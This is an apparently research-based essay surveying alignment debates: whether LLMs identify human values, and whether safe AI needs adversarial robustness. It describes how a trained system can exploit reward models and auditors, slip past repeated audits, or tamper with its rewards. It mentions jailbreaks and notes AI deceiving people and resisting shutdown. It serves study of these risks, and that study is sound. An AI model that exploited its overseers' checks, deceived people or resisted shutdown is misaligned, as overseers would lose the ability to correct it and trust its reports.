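Fernandez's point seems to deserve more weight than the argument about missing noses, because better learning doesn't solve the problem. How much weight depends on what people are asked to judge. Most people can tell whether a summary is polite, but few can tell whether a design for a new chemical plant is safe. Developers can reduce mistakes in the training signal by giving people more time, better information or expert help, but this works only as long as someone can find out which plans were good.

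### Barnett's claim about language models

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was evidence that part of the alignment problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had thought. He did not claim, as people often assume, that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 was trying to promote them.

Barnett's claim was about value identification, the problem of specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and is safe to use as an AI's goal. He thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to solving this about as well as an average person could, at least for outcomes described in text. People can also consult GPT-4 directly, whereas a system that merely understood their values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett distinguished value identification from the problem of getting an AI to pursue the outcomes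 that such a function rates highly, which GPT-4 had not solved.

As evidence that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used a story from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares explained that the order left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. MIRI's side replied that the story illustrated how hard it is to define even a simple goal that stays harmless when a powerful system maximises it, and was never about misunderstanding words.

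### Clear cases and contested ones

Researchers can test Barnett's standard, the judgment of an average person. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with people's votes. The models agreed with people's quick, intuitive votes 62% to 88% of the time, and with their more considered votes about as often. People disagree about dilemmas too, so interpreting these percentages requires knowing how often people agree with each other.

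Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the whole spread of people's and models' answers to 1,618 real-world dilemmas. The models' answers were close to people's where people largely agreed, but the match became significantly worse as people disagreed more. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes the same pattern in decisions about which patient should get a kidney. The models could seem to match people in clear cases, but they diverged sharply in contested ones.

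One reason is that models are often too decisive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses the Moral Machine, a large study that asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. Larger models' preferences resembled people's overall, but were exaggerated and almost deterministic. If 60% of people would have the car swerve and a model always chooses to swerve, its answers match the majority view but don't show that 40% disagree.

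A poor match in contested cases doesn't prove that a model's values are bad, since no single answer would satisfy everyone. But as *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* points out, these are presumably the cases where people most need advice.

Models' verdicts can also change with the wording. Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments from four models on personal conflicts posted on Reddit. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but changed when the story was told from another point of view. The changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. The format of the question mattered even more. When asked for a verdict in three different ways, a model gave the same answer all three times in only 35.7% of cases.

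People are inconsistent about borderline cases too, and a change of narrator may reasonably suggest that the facts are different. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details, such as emotional ones, that psychologists know shift people's moral judgments. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a rule. We should therefore expect a model with human-like judgment to be somewhat sensitive to context. Sensitivity to the question's format is harder to excuse, and it is a serious problem for a value function, because a system that consulted the function could keep changing the format until it got the answer it was looking for.

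More capable models are not necessarily closer to average human judgment. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from all the major providers moved further from a sample of US adults as they became more capable. The comparison used only one sample of people, and developers may intend some of the difference, in which case that part is not a failure to learn average human judgment. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would have violated a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than most people's.

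There is much less evidence about unfamiliar cases. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers and argues that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match people's judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects that such scenarios already point out what is morally relevant. Outside a test, a model has to identify this itself. GPT-6 Sol could presumably have classified stabbing a baby doll as disturbing, but it never recognised the doll on the table.

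Barnett's claim therefore holds up well for ordinary cases where people agree. It is weaker for contested cases and largely untested for new ones.

### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger gave a different answer, which would apply even if models matched human judgment perfectly. Yudkowsky said he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people will approve of. He thought the hard part was getting those values into the preferences a system acts on. Soares likewise said the difficulty was making an AI care, and Bensinger had written an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

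MIRI's side argued that knowledge and goals develop differently because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at many tasks, so training for almost any ability tends to correct them, but a system with bad goals can still be an excellent chemist.

Critics replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour during training just as they penalise bad predictions. This works if the system learns to value what the training rewards. But a system with some other goal might also behave well because it expected that to serve its goal, and training would reward it equally. Barnett's critics and defenders disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce such a system, and a test of moral judgment can't determine that.

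They also disagree about how useful it is to have a model that people can ask. One reply to Barnett was that a programmer could just as easily have an AI phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Defenders answered that a stranger would be too slow and would know too little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it. This seems right, but including the model only makes good advice available, and something still has to ensure that the system follows it.

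Researchers can test whether a model's choices follow its stated judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, separates a model's judgments of what is right, its predictions of what people will do and its own decisions in dilemmas about whether to report someone's crime. The robot experiments by Sun and colleagues found a large gap between judgments and choices. Models refused unsafe requests far less often when they controlled a simulated robot than when they only wrote instructions. This doesn't show that the models had hidden goals, because they may simply have failed to apply their judgments in an unfamiliar setting. Either way, anyone near the robot would face the same danger.

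## Whether safe advanced AI requires adversarial robustness

A system that acted on good moral judgments could still go wrong if something searched for the cases where those judgments fail. For this reason, many alignment researchers think safe advanced AI needs adversarial robustness. They make at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The claims differ in what does the searching. The first is that the main system, the AI that acts in the world, must resist outsiders who want it to misbehave. The second is that helper systems, the models that train or check the main system, must resist the main system. The third is that an agent's values must stay reliable when the agent searches for plans that rate highly by those values.

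### Attacks by outsiders

*Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short online list, warns that an AI's good values may not help if outsiders can make it misbehave and it has enough influence. One concern it lists is that attackers could run their own programs on someone else's computer by using jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Models learn from much the same internet text, so a jailbreak for one may work on others. People have also found jailbreaks that no automated search had found, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model is safe.

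Raff and colleagues argued that most present-day applications don't need robust models, since attackers usually have easier options. That is less reassuring for a very powerful AI, because attackers would have reason to put far more effort into exploiting it. But even a powerful AI may not need to withstand every attack. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues (2023) would consider robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit an AI to cause a catastrophe. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that took part in the attacks on KataGo.

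In one of their examples, a self-driving car's reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. By mistake, it also gives +3 for circling the block whenever the car detects certain stickers on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but not to make the car crash.

### Helpers that the main system can exploit

Gleave and colleagues worry more about helpers. Most plans for aligning advanced AI rely on these helpers because people can't judge everything a powerful system does. If the main system can exploit a helper's flaws, training may produce an AI that satisfies the helper without being aligned. The table gives their ratings, which they call subjective, of five approaches.

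| Approach | How it works | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A model scores the main system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The system copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
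| Imitative amplification | A system that copies people improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Software tests the system or inspects its network | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit the helper is strong when training rewards the main system for raising the helper's score. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so exploits can arise without anyone intending them. Imitation learning gives little incentive because it only rewards matching people's examples, but it also limits the system to roughly human ability. In amplification, the system has information about its own weaknesses but also an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. An error in one answer could still spread to every answer that depends on it.

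Repeated testing can let a misaligned system pass an audit, even though auditing tools seem safer because the main system is not rewarded for fooling them or trained against them. Developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system after one failed test. Suppose they adjust the training and test again after each failure. If every version is misaligned and has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts.

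One critic replied that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be accurate about what the main system currently produces. If the main system starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model, people give the bad outputs low ratings and retrain the reward model. On this view, poor robustness just means developers need more human judgments, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

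FAR.AI's side partly accepted this, but answered that people might have to correct most exploits one by one, which could take an enormous number of judgments. Adversarial training also repeatedly finds and corrects mistakes, yet models trained this way have remained vulnerable. The critic's account fits today's chatbots fairly well. It is less convincing for a system that must far outperform people at some task, because developers would need far more training between human corrections, and people might no longer recognise the exploits.

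### When robustness might arrive

The danger from vulnerable helpers depends on whether researchers solve robustness before they build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If robustness comes first, developers can rely on robust helpers when it matters most. Even if it came only just in time, people could catch many of the earlier exploits, because they could still judge most of AI's work.

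Robustness might instead come after transformative AI. Much of the economy would then depend on AI, so there would be far more money for defences, and AI could do some of the research. Gleave and colleagues see a precedent in cryptography, where codebreakers had the advantage for a long time. The encryption standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but experts still believe that its successor, adopted in 2001, is secure in practice. However, developers would have to use vulnerable helpers to align the first transformative systems. Disconnecting those systems from the internet would keep outsiders away, but it wouldn't protect a helper, which has to interact with the system it trains.

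If AI systems never become adversarially robust, even well-aligned ones will remain open to attack by hostile states or other AIs. The AIs might deter one another by threatening retaliation, agree not to attack, or fall under the control of one dominant AI. Deterrence would be unstable because it is often hard to tell who launched a cyberattack. Gleave and colleagues note that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness, since cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions and even their lives.

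The best image classifiers on RobustBench have become only slightly more robust since 2023, which makes an early solution look unlikely.

### Methods that tolerate flaws

Gleave and colleagues are therefore most hopeful about alignment methods that still work when the models have flaws. They compare robustness to fixing a program's security holes, and fault tolerance to limiting the damage someone could do through one.

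For example, developers can stop the main system from querying its auditing tools and keep the results out of its training. They can also use several helpers of different kinds, so that an exploit has to fool all of them. Suppose an exploit has a 10% chance of fooling each of three helpers. If the chances are independent, it fools all three 0.1% of the time. But adversarial examples often carry over between models. If an exploit that fools one helper has a 60% chance of fooling each of the others, it fools all three 3.6% of the time, or 36 times as often. It therefore helps to combine very different methods, such as adversarial testing and inspection of the network's internals.

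Another proposal is to undo what the main system learned from exploiting a helper. Normally the main system keeps what it learned even after developers correct the helper. Developers could instead return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the corrected helper. A helper would then only need to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. This would require more training, and it works only if someone notices the trick.

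### A planner that finds its own mistakes

A similar conflict could arise inside a single agent. The online discussion *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* began by asking where an adversary would come from if nobody had built a hostile system. One participant answered that the agent's own planner would be the adversary.

The participant described an agent with three networks. A world model predicts what each action leads to, an action network suggests promising actions, and a value network estimates how good the outcomes are. A search program uses all three to explore many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If the value network badly overrates some strange outcome, and the search finds a plan that leads to it, the agent will choose that plan over every good one.

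As with reward models, random errors alone make the highest-rated plan look better than it is, an effect called the optimiser's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in the agent's estimates follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest of 10 estimates is 1.5 standard deviations too high, the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 too high, and the highest of a million is 4.9 too high. This does no harm when the plans are equally good, but it can be disastrous if the agent greatly overestimates a few terrible plans, because a wider search is more likely to find one.

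Another participant objected that an agent could search for its own mistakes but wouldn't necessarily do so. The participant's example was an agent that values diamonds, but whose concept of a diamond also covers certain cheap fakes. During training, the agent was rewarded for thoughts like "study geology", which led to diamonds, but not for thoughts like "look for fakes that my diamond concept accepts". An agent that chooses how to plan would therefore have no particular reason to think about fakes. The planner's critic replied that a new environment might make new kinds of fake possible, and that producing them would be an obvious plan for a search that ranks plans only by estimated value.

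They also disagreed about whether training would remove a habit of trying odd tricks. One participant described an agent that finds a flaw in its value network every 100 training steps, with human corrections taking 50 steps to fix each one. The habit earns rewards for the first 50 steps and none for the next 50, but nothing discourages it, because in this design the corrections change only the value network. The other participant answered that habits which produce real diamonds earn rewards all the time and would gradually crowd out the tricks. Neither had experimental evidence, and the result probably depends on how often the agent finds new flaws.

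### The most face-like face

Soares's reply to Grace reflects the same disagreement. He said he would be impressed only when the most face-like image possible looked human. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, answered that nobody uses face generators that way. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a face. Belrose thought the natural way to get its most face-like image was to set all the numbers to zero, their most probable value. With a well-known generator, this produces a normal face.

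One commenter pointed out that the most probable numbers don't necessarily produce the most probable image. If a generator g turns each list z into a different image x, the probability density of the image is

p(x) = p(z) / |det g′(z)|,

where the denominator measures how much g stretches the space around z. As a one-dimensional example, let z follow the standard normal distribution and let x = e^z. The most probable z is 0, which gives x = 1, but the density of x is highest at about 0.37.

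The main reply to Belrose was that an AI with a goal needs more than the ability to produce typical examples. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay has to recognise excellence, including in essays unlike any written before. If a learned score is the measure of excellence, then the highest-scoring essay matters, just as the highest-scoring face did in Soares's argument.

A defender of generators suggested that an AI could plan the way image generators make pictures, by combining a model of plausible futures with a score for how good each one is. This would keep its plans close to things that ordinarily happen. The critic agreed that it would prevent the strangest results, but only by accepting somewhat worse results in exchange for more typical ones. That matters little for faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one, but it could matter a great deal in medicine,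 where a cure for an incurable disease would have to be unlike existing treatments.

Belrose seems right about how people use generators, and the critics seem right about agents that maximise a learned score. It remains an open question whether advanced AI has to be such an agent.

### Values that guide the search

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, think safe advanced AI doesn't require adversarial robustness. Turner agrees that it is hopeless to build an AI that only wants high marks from a grader, because some plan will always fool the grader. Even if a group of people spent 5,000 years judging each plan, some plan would impair their thinking and make them give it a huge score. But in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", because an agent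 can value something without trying to maximise its own evaluations.

Turner compares two boys whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants his mother to rate his behaviour highly, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As they get cleverer, the first boy realises that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. Eventually he looks for anything that would raise his rating. The second boy has no reason to look for such tricks. He also avoids situations that might stop him wanting to work hard, because he would then work less.

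Pope argues that values don't have to be robust, using people as the example. A genie could write a 30,000-word book designed to convince you that it contained the solution to AI alignment. You might find it completely convincing, but that would be no reason to think the solution was real. People know they can be fooled, and they mostly avoid situations where they would act against their values. Turner adds that values can survive small changes. Someone who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still like candy.

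People are only a partial precedent, though, because they can't search through millions of plans and because they do seek out some things that exploit their tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of ice cream, which our ancestors never ate but many people now prefer to the foods our tastes evolved for.

Another critic pointed out that Turner compared a flawed grader with a perfectly chosen set of values, when in practice both would be imperfect. An agent that wants high marks might manipulate its grader, while an agent with values slightly different from human ones might compete with people for resources. Turner's design therefore replaces one kind of failure with another, which may or may not be easier to avoid.

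### Whether reinforcement learning produces such agents

Turner says his argument is about what an agent wants after training, not about using a grader during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, including exploits the agent found by accident. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured doesn't require an agent that wants high scores. An agent rewarded for merely appearing to grasp a ball could come to value the appearance, and pursue it as sincerely as Turner's second boy pursues hard work.

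In a later exchange, a defender of Turner's approach doubted that robust rewards were the right remedy. Even if they were needed, the defender argued, they would have to be accurate only in the situations the agent encounters, and only until it is clever enough to steer its own training. That would be a much weaker requirement than accuracy in every possible situation. But reinforcement learning also changes which situations the agent encounters, and it favours those that the reward model scores too highly. So even if Turner and Pope are right about trained agents, reward models still need to be fairly robust during training.

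Some systems make each choice by maximising a learned score. Best-of-n selection does exactly this, and KataGo's search comes close. KataGo is mixed evidence that planning is dangerous, because its blind spot for rings became a serious problem only when an opponent steered the game towards them. In self-play, many of the mistakes its search led it into would have lost it games, so training could correct them. An AI with long-term plans in the real world would often have no such check before it acted.

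It therefore seems possible for an agent to have flawed values without its own planning exploiting the flaws. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning reliably produces such agents, and designs that choose plans purely by a learned score don't produce them.

### Image recognition as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that adversarial images are a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases, people try to use examples to teach a machine a judgment they can't define. The machine's answers match theirs on almost everything they test, but it makes mistakes that are too rare to find by chance, though a deliberate search finds them easily. Fort thinks researchers should solve the problem for images first, because the image problem is narrower and has established tests. He quoted Nicholas Carlini, who researches adversarial attacks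 and told an AI safety workshop that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere".

Fort and a colleague had just published their own defence. It gives a network copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers. The defence seemed robust without adversarial training. When a program started from a blank image and changed it to raise the network's score for "cat", the result had recognisable cat features.

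Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence was hiding its gradients. They replaced the step that combines the layers' answers with a simple average, attacked this easier model, and used the resulting images against the original. They also averaged their gradients over many samples of the random noise. On 100 test images, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (An earlier version of their evaluation had allowed changes that were ten times too large, a bug that Fort discovered.)

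This result also matters for the argument about faces, because a classifier can pass something like Soares's test by giving its highest scores to images that look right to people, and still fail on most attacked photographs. Fort has continued to treat such failures as a form of misalignment, including in a 2026 paper with Salvatore and Ganguli on perceptual manifolds.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis (2024) traces a related disagreement to 2018. Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep odd flaws, or "squiggles", that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computation would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would work given a large enough network and enough data. Gaziv and colleagues had used robust networks to make images that changed what people saw, and Davis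 thought these images favoured Christiano's view.

Later evidence partly supports each of them. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimates suggest that current training methods could bring image classifiers close to human robustness, as Christiano might have hoped, but only with an unrealistic amount of computation. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers still disagree with people about many images that are very unlike ordinary photographs.

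Even a complete solution to adversarial examples in images might not carry over to values. One reader of Davis's essay objected that adversarial training needs a limit on what an attacker can change and a correct label for each altered image. A superintelligent planner has no obvious limit, and people may not know the right label for an outcome that nobody has imagined.

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay that also treats robustness as necessary for alignment, points out another difference. Write R for the intended reward and ν for the effect of tampering, so that the agent receives

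R + ν.

An outside attacker chooses ν to harm the agent's performance. An agent that can tamper with its own rewards would make ν as large as possible, and a defence against harmful tampering gives it no reason to refuse tampering in its favour. The essay proposes making the agent's behaviour independent of the state of its reward channel. That condition alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that tampered whatever the channel's state would also meet it.

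### How human-like safe motives must be

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, made the most detailed recent case that AI can be safe without fully robust values. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI a tangle of strange drives that would be disastrous in a superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, and that an AI which relentlessly maximised slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which leaves more room for error.

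He compares recognising unfamiliar pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. A network can do the first reliably even if its concept of a cat differs from ours, while the second exaggerates every difference between its concept and ours. Refusing to seize power seems to him more like the first task, because the AI only has to recognise which actions are forbidden. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

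Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. That AI would still be safe if the two concepts also matched in the dangerous situations it actually met. People also disagree about edge cases of honesty but can still trust one another.

Carlsmith acknowledges that some AIs will have to pursue long-term results. An AI told to make money within certain rules has a reason to look for profitable actions that the rules fail to exclude. Suppose a filter wrongly allows one in a million of the forbidden actions it checks, and its mistakes are independent. If the AI considers 1,000 forbidden actions, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one gets through. If it considers 10 million, at least one almost certainly will. So a filter may need to be very robust if the AI searches widely enough. Part of Carlsmith's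 answer is to limit an AI's opportunities to seize power, which is easier with an AI of intermediate ability than with a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have many new options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid a sudden jump by making an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then training and testing it at its new level. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AI with strange motives.

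Yudkowsky has since put less weight on the idea that leaving out one human value would ruin everything. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to come that close to human values. He expects an AI's values to fit roughly during training, but then to be best satisfied by outcomes far from what people hoped for.

### Evidence that would move each side

Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly robustness improves with scale, compared with general ability. If robustness improved faster, vulnerable helper systems would become less of a worry, and if it improved more slowly, the gap between ability and robustness would keep growing. They also want researchers to attack strong programs for other games, such as Leela Chess Zero, and programs trained by methods other than self-play. Their view that AI systems are exploitable by default would be less plausible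 if determined attackers found no serious flaws in several such systems.

Researchers could also test Turner and Pope's claim by training agents with a reward model that has a known flaw, making sure the agents never encounter the flaw during training, and then telling them about it and letting them exploit it. If the agents regularly declined, even with time to consider many plans, that would support Turner and Pope. If they exploited the flaw more often the longer they planned, that would support those who see the planner as an adversary.

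Carlsmith wants researchers to train AI to choose permitted actions in one range of situations and test its choices in others. Good results would support him most if the new situations included real opportunities to break the rules, and if the AI wasn't behaving well merely because it suspected a test. He also asks his opponents for an argument he thinks they haven't provided, that a small difference in an AI's idea of honesty or obedience would usually lead it to seize power. An AI that behaved well throughout training and then tried to take control in pursuit of a strange goal would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. When Carlsmith wrote, he had seen AI deceive people and resist being shut down, but mostly for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task.
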